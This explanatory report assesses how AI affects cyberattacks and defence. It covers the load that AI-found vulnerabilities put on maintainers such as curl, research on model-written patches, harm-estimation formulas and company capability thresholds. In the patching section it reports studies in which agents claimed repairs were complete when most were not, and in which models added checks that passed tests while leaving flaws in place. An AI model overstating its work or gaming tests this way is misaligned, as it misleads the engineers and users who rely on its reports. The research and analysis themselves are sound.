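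VulnCheck's main criticism still holds after these corrections, because even by the higher count, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them. Both sides have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models. The figures also leave out flaws that Glasswing's partners fix in their own products. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June. These partners include large companies with paid engineers, so they may have patched a much larger share, but outsiders can't check this.

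### What maintainers receive

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, an open-source data transfer program that thousands of applications include. His posts record in detail how one well-run project has handled security reports. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes a manageable workload of three or four reports a week. One of the seven people on the security team usually answered within an hour. Assessing a report took from hours to several days, and most reports turned out not to describe a security problem.

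At that time many of the reports were worthless chatbot text, and they became so frequent that curl closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. Stenberg had already noticed that AI tools could also find flaws that other tools missed (Brockmeier 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

By April the false reports had largely stopped. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the team was confirming 15 to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. Many of the others described real bugs that did not affect security. However, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Maintainers of Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, but the poll was informal, and maintainers without the problem had less reason to answer.

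Better vulnerability reports can mean more work for maintainers. They can close a false report as soon as they recognise it, but a true one needs a patch, tests, a public warning and often separate fixes for older versions. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, according to Stenberg, quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026). Its maintainers refused all vulnerability reports during July to rest (Stenberg, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, 2026). They do not know whether attackers benefited from the pause.

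The October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, and the team prepared 55 patches to update three older versions, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* letter of 16 October 2026. Reports then arrived at about ten a day, and by his letter of 24 October the team had 13 more confirmed vulnerabilities to deal with.

Two days later curl began to handle all low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that this lets anyone help, and that more than 90% of submissions fall below high severity. Working in public also lets attackers read about a minor flaw before there is a fix. The team accepted that risk because it could no longer keep up in private.

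On 5 November, the curl project received an email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic had announced in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The scanner rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the reports came with test cases and often with suggested patches. Four days later, 34 of the reports had been published. By VulnCheck's count, curl had decided that 19 of these were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet ruled on the other nine.

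So curl had accepted six of the 25 reports it had decided on, or 24%. Anthropic's outside firms, which had not reviewed these reports, confirm 94% of those they do review. But they count any real bug, even one the maintainer does not intend to fix, so their figure is a poor guide to how many reports a maintainer will accept. Models also tend to rate flaws as more serious than maintainers do, which makes it harder for a small team to decide what to repair first. In one analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

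Money for more maintainers would help. The Atlantic Council reports that seven organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have given $12.5 million in grants for this work. If a skilled maintainer costs $150,000 a year, the grants would pay for about six weeks of work on each of the 680 projects that Anthropic has sent reports to. But money can't quickly replace people who know the code. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library, will stop work on it in April 2027, and Stenberg doubts that a new team will appear in time.

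### Can models write the repairs?

If models could write reliable patches, maintainers would have much less to do. Early results were encouraging. On BountyBench, the 2025 test that used flaws from bug bounties, the best agents repaired 36 of the 40 flaws, while the best agent at exploiting them managed 27. But a repair passed if it stopped the known exploit and kept the program working, so a real attacker might still succeed with a different exploit. The flaws were also public, so the models might have seen the official fixes.

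Once a flaw is public, a model may read the warning, the exploit or the fix during training, or an agent may look it up during the test. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) examined both problems in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*. Either problem could produce a high score without skill, and could favour attackers or defenders, since people publish both exploits and fixes.

The researchers therefore built five test environments around flaws with no published solutions. Four used flaws they had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched. For the fifth, they built a modified communication protocol. This greatly reduces the risk that a model has seen the answer, although the researchers note that the training data may still have contained something relevant.

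In each environment, agents attempted an attack and a repair based on the same flaw, with three hours for each task. Fixed test programs gave scores from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and a repair also had to keep the software working. These are the averages for seven combinations of model and scaffold:

| Environment | Attack | Repair | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | +0.167 |
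| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | +0.055 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | −0.190 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | −0.333 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | −0.520 |

Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. The two tasks have different marking schemes, so a repair score of 0.5 isn't necessarily better than an attack score of 0.33. Scores of zero are easier to interpret, and in environments C and D0 no agent earned any credit for a repair, although some made progress on the attack. Still, the researchers chose five environments that matched their own expertise, and a split of three to two is very weak evidence about software in general.

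The open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 0.593 on attack, almost the same as Claude Opus 5 at 0.600, and had the highest repair score of any model, at 0.315. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.133 on attack, well below Kimi K3's 0.519, although Sol outperforms K3 on other hacking tests. The scaffold or the developer's safeguards may have lowered Sol's score, so these scores are not a reliable ranking of the models.

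Heldt and colleagues also tested three older systems on 209 published memory flaws:

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

An attack here only had to trigger the flaw, not exploit it fully. GPT-5.3-Codex did better at repair than at attack, but the difference could be chance. It mostly reflects weaker attacks, since the model repaired only three fewer flaws than GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 triggered all 20 flaws in which a program uses memory it has already released, but repaired only 11 of them. On a separate set of encryption tasks, repair scored higher than attack in both environments. The balance between attack and repair evidently depends on the kind of flaw as well as the model.

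Scores were much higher on the published flaws than on the unpublished ones. This could be because the models had seen some of the answers, but the published flaws may also have been easier, and the models and scoring were different. The study can't separate these explanations.

The researchers then tested whether defensive changes that stopped the original exploit would also stop others. At least one other exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 tests, or 18%. Some tests involved unfinished work, so the figure may be too high for finished patches. It may also be too low, because some software that survived might have failed against an exploit that nobody tried. The tests came from overlapping sessions, so they provide less evidence than 524 independent tests would.

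In another experiment, an attacking agent and a defending agent took turns on the same software, and the attacker could read each patch. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. This count overstates the attacker's advantage, because the attacker also won whenever a patch broke the program, and the researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail. But the setup is realistic for open-source software, where anyone can read a patch.

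Agents also often overestimated their own repairs. Of the 12 repairs to unpublished flaws that agents claimed were complete, nine did not earn full marks. In a further experiment, telling a GPT-6 Sol agent to review its work in a structured way improved one of nine repairs and left the other eight scores unchanged.

*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by the security team at the password manager company 1Password, points to the same conclusion. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six complex real flaws. The models rarely closed every known route to the flaw without changing how the program behaved. They often repaired only some of the faulty code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. The researchers picked difficult flaws, so routine repairs probably go better.

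For now, a model's patch is a useful draft that an engineer who knows the code must check. This also applies to large automated searches, such as OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel. Models with offensive skill could help check each patch by attacking it before release, since many of the failures Heldt and colleagues found appeared only when somebody tried a second exploit.

### Release and installation

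On 13 October 2026, Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 flaws, more than in the whole of 2020, its previous record year. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft credits language models with finding so many. September's batch of nearly 1,000 was about ten times the normal monthly number. Microsoft has paid engineers and controls its own code, so it can act on AI findings much faster than most volunteer projects can.

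Microsoft's customers then have to install the updates, and many companies test them first in case they break other software. One update can contain many fixes, so fixing 1,400 flaws doesn't take 1,400 installations, but a larger update has more changes that could cause problems. Krebs quotes a security manager who suggests starting with the 26 Microsoft flaws that CISA had added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities that year. Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 by then, so this would save a great deal of work. However, CISA lists a flaw only after somebody has exploited it, so waiting for the listing would not protect the first victims.

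Installing patches may be the slowest step. In October 2026, *Infosecurity* magazine reported a finding by the credit rating company Moody's that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. Many attacks begin within a week of a flaw's publication, so attackers often have most of those three months to exploit it. Anthropic argues in its June work on published flaws that a large fraction of real harm comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices.

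Some owners can't install a fix even when they want to. Stenberg describes a meeting with a large American power company whose scanner had correctly flagged several known flaws in an old copy of curl's library on its Windows machines. The company asked the curl team to help update it, but the team couldn't, because another application had installed the file and only whoever built that copy could safely replace it. The curl project's later fixes had not yet reached those machines.

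### How long each advantage lasts

Early access to the best models gives defenders a temporary advantage. Open-weight models have trailed the best models by about four to seven months. If owners take three months to install a patch, defenders have only one to four months to find and confirm the flaw, repair it and release the patch. Each new model gives defenders another head start, but only on flaws that earlier models could not find. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic widened access for defenders in October, but experts still saw repair as the bottleneck.

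Knowledge of the code is a longer-lasting advantage. The maker of a closed program has the source code and outsiders usually do not, which helps as long as models work better with source code. Attackers can read open-source code too, but its developers still know it better. In the study by Heldt and colleagues, hints about the flaw's location raised repair scores by 0.11 to 0.19 in three of the five environments. Developers can often supply such hints if they have time.

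Over several years, the number of remaining flaws matters most. A program has a limited number of them, so defenders could in principle remove most of what a model can find. But developers also add new flaws as they change the code. If they add a flaws a year, and defenders remove a share f of the existing ones each year, then:

flaws next year = (1 − f) × flaws this year + a

The number of flaws levels off at a / f, where a is the number added each year and f is the fraction of existing flaws removed each year. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and gains 100 a year. If defenders remove 10% a year, the total stays at 1,000. If AI helps them remove 50% a year, it falls to 600 after one year and 300 after three, and eventually approaches 200. Stenberg mentions a suggestion that discoveries will level off within a few years, as they did with fuzzing, but also notes that the curl team keeps adding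 flaws. AI could lower a by checking new code before release, or raise it by helping people write more code that they do not fully understand.

Removing half of the flaws helps most if they are the ones attackers would have found, and there is some evidence that they are. Stenberg thinks other people would probably have reported the same 45 curl issues if Anthropic had not, and curl often receives several detailed reports of the same bug. In CyberGym's search for new flaws, the stronger model found four of the seven flaws that the weaker model found. These numbers are small, but they suggest that defenders who search with a strong model can remove many of the flaws that weaker models would find. That would protect well-maintained software from attackers below expert level for as long as defenders keep searching.

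Only machines that get the updates benefit. Each published patch makes a machine that never gets updated less safe, because it gives attackers another known flaw to use. The danger lasts until the owner replaces the machine, which can take a decade or more for industrial or medical equipment. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, expect attackers to enter through such neglected systems and move on to more valuable ones.

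Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build strong hacking agents first and use them under controlled conditions, since attackers will get such agents anyway. This could help defenders test patches and decide which flaws are urgent. It would do little for a system owner who has nobody to install the patches.

Small organisations have this problem as long as they have to install updates themselves. If each of the 3,000 dental clinics runs its own copy of the appointment software, the firm's patch protects only the clinics that install it. If the firm runs the software for all of them on its own servers, one update fixes the flaw for every clinic on the same day, but a flaw that attackers find first would expose every clinic at once.

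## How is the total risk estimated?

Several research groups have tried to work out how much harm AI-assisted attacks add in total. They start from the same formula. For one kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is:

expected harm = N × P × h

The expected harm from each kind of attack is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The total risk is the sum over all kinds of attack.

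Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success does $100,000 of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year. Now suppose cheap AI help leads them to make 5,000 attempts a year without making them more skilled. They still succeed 1% of the time, but against smaller victims who lose $50,000 each. The expected harm rises to $2.5 million a year.

Most attacks take several steps, all of which must succeed, so P is a product:

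P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of completing a step once the attacker has completed the steps before it. If an attack has four steps with chances of 50%, 40%, 50% and 10%, P is 1%. Doubling any one of these chances doubles P. However, a 50% chance can at most double, while the 10% chance could rise tenfold, so AI help can raise P the most at the step attackers are least likely to complete.

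If an attacker can try two independent ways to complete a step, one with a 30% chance of success and the other with a 40% chance, the chance that at least one works is 58%, by the same calculation as for repeated attempts.

The arithmetic is simple, but realistic numbers are hard to find. Attackers don't publish their failures, and many victims never report an attack.

### What cybercrime already costs

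To estimate how much harm AI adds, researchers need a figure for the harm that would occur without it. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They compared 27 estimates, 20 of which they derived from other organisations' data.

Published figures range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars, partly because they measure different things. A 2018 RAND report used three methods and got totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. Two of the methods calculate what attackers could destroy, regardless of how likely an attack is. The third applies the losses from about 900 unusually costly incidents to whole industries, and its total is about 22% of the world's economic output. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore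 treat RAND's figures as theoretical maximums.

Their own estimate has three parts, and the one for businesses shows how much depends on judgement. It starts from a 2025 UK government survey of 2,180 businesses, 43% of which had noticed a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 16% had suffered some damage, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. This comes to about $726 for each business in the country, which Lukosiute and colleagues scale up:

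$726 × 3 × 1.4 million × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $176 billion

The 3 allows for incidents other than the worst one, and 1.4 million is the number of UK businesses with employees. The 1.8 adds the public sector, and the 32 scales the result from the UK economy to the world economy. Lukosiute and colleagues round the answer to $200 billion.

The factor of 3 is a guess, because the survey collected only the cost of each business's worst incident, and the affected businesses had about 20 attacks each on average. The global total would be about $59 billion if only the worst attack cost anything, and about $1.2 trillion if all 20 were equally bad.

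The second part is about $200 billion in losses to individuals, which Lukosiute and colleagues estimate by scaling up a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults. The third is $100 billion of spending on defence. The world spends roughly $200 billion a year on cybersecurity, but some of that pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the business figure already includes. They have no data on the split, so they assume that half goes to defence.

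Losses reported to the FBI, which totaled $16.6 billion for 2024, give a rough check. If losses in each country are proportional to its GDP, the global total is about $630 billion if 10% of American victims report their losses and about $70 billion if 90% do.

The $500 billion is too broad a measure of attacks on software because it includes online fraud, much of which involves no hacking. It also leaves out stolen trade secrets, damaged reputations and other indirect costs, so it understates the total harm from cybercrime.

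Because the baseline is so large, even a 0.2% rise would add $1 billion a year, and a 20% rise would add $100 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that the data are too poor to directly detect increases caused by AI. Even a $100 billion increase would be only a ninth of the width of their confidence interval.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

SaferAI's study of December 2025 estimates each part of the formula with and without AI. Murray and colleagues chose nine scenarios and graded the attackers on RAND's scale from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (the most capable states):

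| Scenario | Attackers | Estimated harm with 2025 models |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing (deceptive messages) against businesses | OC1 | Higher, with the largest rise |
| Data theft using bought passwords | OC2 | Higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | OC2 | Higher |
| Flooding a service with traffic to shut it down | OC3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against small firms | OC3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against large firms | OC3 | Lower |
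| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | OC4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | OC4 | Higher |
| Espionage | OC5 | Lower |

For each scenario, they first estimated four risk factors for attackers who get no useful help from AI: P, h, and the two components of N (the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker). They used incident reports, case studies, and data from police and security companies, and an expert reviewed each scenario. They broke the chance of success down by attack step, using MITRE ATT&CK categories.

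They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI model of a given skill level. They defined skill by the hardest task the AI could complete on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and on BountyBench, the set of real flaws from bug bounties. The "2025 models" in the table represent the best scores as of October 2025, which were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. They made a second set of estimates for a hypothetical AI that can complete every task on both.

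Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI skill. For each one, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. Experienced forecasters then led an online discussion of the experts' disagreements, and the experts gave a second set of answers.

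For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of the experts. They gave it descriptions of five imaginary specialists and asked it to answer as each of them. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The last stage is Monte Carlo sampling. A program picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible totals. Each total uses a single expert's answers because an expert who expects more attackers may also expect more damage.

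Estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios with 2025 models, and rose further with an AI that could do every task. No single factor explained most of the rise across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause, partly because the simulated experts expected police attention and a lack of infrastructure to limit attempts. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse.

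Murray and colleagues define volume uplift as a ratio:

volume uplift = (attackers × attempts each, with AI) / (attackers × attempts each, without AI)

In the example at the start of this section, the volume uplift is 5. The chance of success stays the same and the harm per success halves, so the total grows by a factor of 5 × 1 × 0.5, or 2.5. In the study, volume uplift was largest for phishing and for data theft with bought passwords. In the ransomware estimates, AI drew more attackers to small firms but hardly any more to large ones. This fits the economic argument that cheap help mainly endangers victims who were not worth attacking before, although both ransomware estimates are opinions about what would happen.

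The two falls in the table may come largely from the method. The simulated experts thought that the AI of the time could slow skilled attackers down or mislead them, but they also gave much narrower ranges than the original estimates had. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues calculate the average as:

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose the original estimate is 10 attackers, with a range of 1 to 100 and an average of 23.5. If a simulated expert also guesses 10 but gives a range of 5 to 15, the average falls to 10. The expected harm falls by more than half, even though the best guess is the same.

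The simulated experts can be compared with real ones only on ransomware against small firms. There, the real experts predicted a much larger increase in total harm, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups' probabilities were close, differing by 6% on average. But the simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and these differences compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If two factors are each 70% lower, the total is about one-eleventh as large.

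This suggests that the other eight estimates are too low if the human experts were right, but they may not have been. For one factor, an expert's estimate with AI help was a third of the value without it, apparently because the expert ignored the original figure. Another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI skill. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

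The scores are also out of date. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the best result on Cybench at about 93% by July 2026, so the estimates for an AI that can do every task are probably a better guide to late 2026 than those for 2025 models.

### Dividing up the $500 billion

Anterola and colleagues take the $500 billion baseline and divide it among ten kinds of attack. For phishing, they suppose that attackers make 80 million attempts a year and that 10% succeed, at $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. They then ask how much harm Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it online. They assume 20% more phishing attempts and a 12% success rate for the extra ones:

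0.2 × 80 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

They do the same for the other nine kinds of attack, which fall into five levels of attacker:

| Type of attack, from least to most skilled attackers | Baseline per year | Added by AI per year |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Business email fraud and ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
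| Ransomware and data theft against large firms | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Zero-day attacks and attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure and whole nations | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from the two least skilled levels, so if the estimate is right, most of the harm doesn't require elite skill. Even for an AI that never completed AISI's range "The Last Ones", the calculation gives $49.9 billion. But Anterola and colleagues chose how to split the harm among the levels, adjusting the rows to add up to $500 billion, and they say the large share for unskilled attacks is a modelling choice.

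Most of their other inputs are guesses too, including the number of attempts, the harm per success and the extra attempts due to AI. The main exceptions are the $500 billion total and the 60% success rate they use for attacks on large firms. The 60% comes from Mythos Preview completing "The Last Ones" in six of ten runs.

The 60% is almost certainly too high for real companies, because the cyber range had no active defenders and the AI started inside the network. Anterola and colleagues get 8.4% when they multiply estimates for each step of a similar attack, most of them from SaferAI's study. They acknowledge the gap between the two figures but do not resolve it. Using 8.4% would lower the estimated added harm to large firms from $18 billion to $2.5 billion, and the estimated total to about $52 billion.

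Another assumption makes the total too low. The calculation counts only extra attempts, which assumes that existing attackers gain nothing from AI. If the 12% success rate applied to all phishing attempts, phishing would add $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

Anterola and colleagues then multiply the added harm by a factor for how the developer releases the AI, with public online access set at 1:

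| Who can use the AI | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, online | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, online, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Approved customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

When a model is released only to approved customers, the multiplier is lowest for unskilled attackers, who would rarely pass an identity check, and highest for states, which can pose as legitimate companies. Open weights get the highest multiplier because the developer can no longer control their use. These multipliers are also guesses, and no one has measured how much misuse each kind of release prevents.

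Every dollar figure increases with the baseline. Public online access would add between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion a year across the baseline's confidence interval. The only claim Anterola and colleagues make strongly is that it would add more than $1 billion, a reference point in their proposal for when companies should add safeguards.

Anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched the later Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, so the open-weight row is no longer hypothetical. An increase of $135.8 billion would be 27% of the baseline.

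### When one step affects the next

Multiplying the average success rates of an attack's steps gives too low an estimate if the same thing makes every step easier. Suppose an attack has six steps, and each works 90% of the time against the half of companies that are poorly defended and 10% of the time against the half that are well defended. Each step's average success rate is 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But about 27% of attacks would succeed, because attacks on poorly defended companies get through all six steps about 53% of the time.

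The formula avoids this error if each p is the chance of completing a step given that the earlier steps succeeded. An attacker who completes the first step has probably found a poorly defended company, so the chance of completing the second is 82%. Murray and colleagues asked for conditional probabilities like this one, and Anterola and colleagues point out that multiplying them gives an exact result.

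People may struggle to make such estimates, because an attacker may use the same technique several times in one attack, and each use may make the next one easier. Murray and colleagues accept that combining these effects into a single number is hard for experts and may reduce the quality of their answers.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows from each quantity to the ones it influences. The modeller specifies how likely each value of a quantity is, given the values of the quantities that influence it. In the six-step example, the quality of a company's defences would have an arrow to every step. If an attacker completed the first step, the probability that the company was poorly defended would rise from 50% to 90%, and the attacker's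 chances of completing the remaining steps would rise as a result.

The January 2026 proposal from the University of California, Berkeley, offers a method but does not estimate total harm. Jackson and colleagues argue that test scores alone are not enough to assess risk, because harm also depends on what attackers do and whom they attack. A network can combine test results with incident reports and expert judgement, and researchers can update it as evidence arrives. In a case study of phishing, they separate the effects of AI into more convincing messages, better targeting, automated infrastructure and greater volume, and also consider how AI helps to detect phishing.

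SaferAI's scenarios use simple Bayesian networks with few arrows. Adding arrows would make the scenarios more realistic but would require many more estimates. A step that depends on five yes-or-no conditions needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination. Murray and colleagues decided against modelling typical networks in detail partly because experts might be unable to supply so many numbers.

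One kind of attack can also depend on another. For example, one criminal might steal a password that another buys to install ransomware. A total that counts the full harm of both crimes may count some of it twice. Anterola and colleagues suggest that later versions address this by tracing each attack to its final outcome.

### When defenders respond

Neither calculation includes new defences. Murray and colleagues left them out because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, though they say their method could include them. So far, AI has helped defenders find flaws much faster than they can repair them, which partly supports leaving out new defences. But defenders also use AI to filter phishing messages and detect intruders.

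Anterola and colleagues tested how much the omission matters. If AI defences prevented half of the added harm from the two least skilled levels, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. If they prevented all of it, about $18 billion would remain. Anterola and colleagues take this as evidence that the harm would still be large, but nearly all of that $18 billion depends on the 60% success rate from a network without defenders. With their other estimate of the success rate, 8.4%, less than $3 billion would remain.

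Lukosiute and colleagues go further and say that AI could reduce cybercrime overall. Their baseline might not show the reduction, because it counts defence spending as a cost. If companies doubled that spending and stopped every additional attack, the total would still rise by $100 billion.

### From test scores to dollars

The weakest step in SaferAI's method is inferring criminals' behaviour from benchmark scores. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect the two. Phishing had the largest estimated increase with 2025 models, but neither benchmark tests whether an AI can deceive people, so the simulated experts had to judge persuasion from scores on technical exercises.

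Murray and colleagues reply that the alternatives also have limits. Controlled trials, such as RAND's trial with novices, directly measure how much AI helps. But they are expensive, they cover only the AI that exists at the time, and nobody can run a realistic one with a state's best hackers. Expert estimates can also cover future AI, and the nuclear industry has long used them for accidents too rare to measure.

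Another reply is that explicit numbers are easier to criticise than vague forecasts. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), points out that a forecast of a "significant" rise is hard to prove wrong. If a calculation predicted ten times the damage and no effect appeared in the yearly figures, researchers would know to review the calculation.

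This works only when the predicted increase is large. A tenfold rise in a $500 billion total would be obvious, but the $67.9 billion in Anterola and colleagues' estimate is about 14% of the baseline, well within the uncertainty. The parts of the formula are easier to test than the total. Researchers could check, for example, whether the number of attackers grows as predicted or whether more small firms become victims. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for signs of AI-written code in malware and following criminals' discussions of AI tools.

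### Rare, very large attacks

Average harm is especially hard to estimate when one event could cause more harm than many ordinary years combined. Suppose an attack costing $100 billion has a 2% chance of happening each year. It adds $2 billion a year to the expected harm, but there is an 82% chance that it won't happen in a given decade, and an estimate based only on that decade's losses would then put the risk from such attacks at zero.

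SaferAI's method probably handles such events poorly. Experts give a range around the average, and Murray and colleagues say people struggle to judge the likelihood and size of extreme cases this way. They recommend modelling these cases separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount.

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, did this for one kind of disaster, worms that destroy or lock data. A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Halstead and Righetti estimate that in 2017 the WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worse versions of these attacks could have caused around $100 billion.

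Security experts and forecasters surveyed between July 2025 and January 2026 estimated the risk in 2026 from worms that cause $10 billion or more in damage. They gave one estimate assuming no further progress in AI, and another assuming that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the powerful exploits such worms need, and that an open-weight AI without safeguards was available. The median estimate of the chance of at least one such worm was roughly three times as high in the second case. Median expected damage was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars a year.

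Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, and they disagreed widely about what states would do and how capable mid-level attackers are. Even the cost of past attacks is uncertain. Lukosiute and colleagues, whose study shares two authors with this one, cite a high-end figure of $10 billion for WannaCry, ten times Halstead and Righetti's estimate.

Halstead and Righetti treat their results as a guide to the order of magnitude, and argue that explicit estimates usefully supplement intuition even when they are very uncertain. In their analysis, writing the exploit is much harder than the rest of the work, so AI that cannot help with it would add little to this risk. Many common attacks don't need such an exploit, so the same AI could still add a lot to the ordinary losses in the baseline.

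Estimates of the risk from attacks on power grids can draw on even less historical data. A July 2026 study by Matthew van der Merwe, listed in GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, considers a catastrophic attack on the US grid. Such an attack would have to cut off power to around 100 million people for about a week, roughly 10,000 times the disruption caused by the largest recorded cyberattack on a grid.

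## How do company safety rules treat capability below expert level?

Several AI companies have published thresholds for hacking ability, which are levels of capability at which the company promises stronger safeguards before it releases a model or, sometimes, develops it further. According to Anterola and colleagues, the leading companies committed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to setting thresholds, and laws in California and the European Union increasingly require them. Most companies wrote their thresholds with severe attacks in mind, so it is not obvious whether the rules cover a model that only makes ordinary attacks cheap.

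### What the thresholds cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for hacking, High and Critical. Jackson and colleagues reproduce Google DeepMind's and Amazon's thresholds. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July.

| Company | The threshold applies if a model | It depends on | Could many ordinary attacks trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
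| OpenAI, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | What the model can do | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical | Builds zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | What the model can do | No |
| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Added harm | Perhaps |
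| Amazon | Lets a moderately skilled person find new, valuable vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | What the model adds to a person's ability | Probably not |
| Anthropic | No threshold for hacking in this policy | | No |

OpenAI's High level is the only one of these that scale alone can clearly trigger. OpenAI gives two examples of removing a bottleneck, which are automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" and automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It introduces them with "including", so other cases could qualify. In the dental clinic example, the criminal's limited time was the bottleneck, and a cheap model could remove it without any new technique. OpenAI also describes the risk behind this level as a greater volume of existing attacks.

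OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, about two months before a model first completed the range "The Last Ones" in AISI's tests. The High level has therefore covered models that could not finish that range.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, is less clear. It has three tiers. The middle tier repeats the wording of High but refers to uplift for "small organizations", which may or may not include a lone criminal. The lowest tier covers help with known attack methods, and one of its examples is a coordinated campaign against several organisations. Inexpensive help with ordinary attacks could therefore count as High in one document and belong in the lowest tier of the other.

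Google DeepMind's threshold depends on added harm. Because expected harm is a sum, many small losses could in principle reach a "severe scale". But the threshold covers only high-impact attacks, which seems to exclude thefts of $10,000 each, and it doesn't define "severe scale" or "high-impact" with a number. Anterola and colleagues, who still quoted the September 2025 wording in July 2026, point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold.

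Amazon counts only the help a model gives beyond other publicly available research and tools. If open-weight models count as public tools, each stronger release makes the threshold harder for a model with the same abilities to reach. Google DeepMind avoids this problem by comparing against a world without generative AI.

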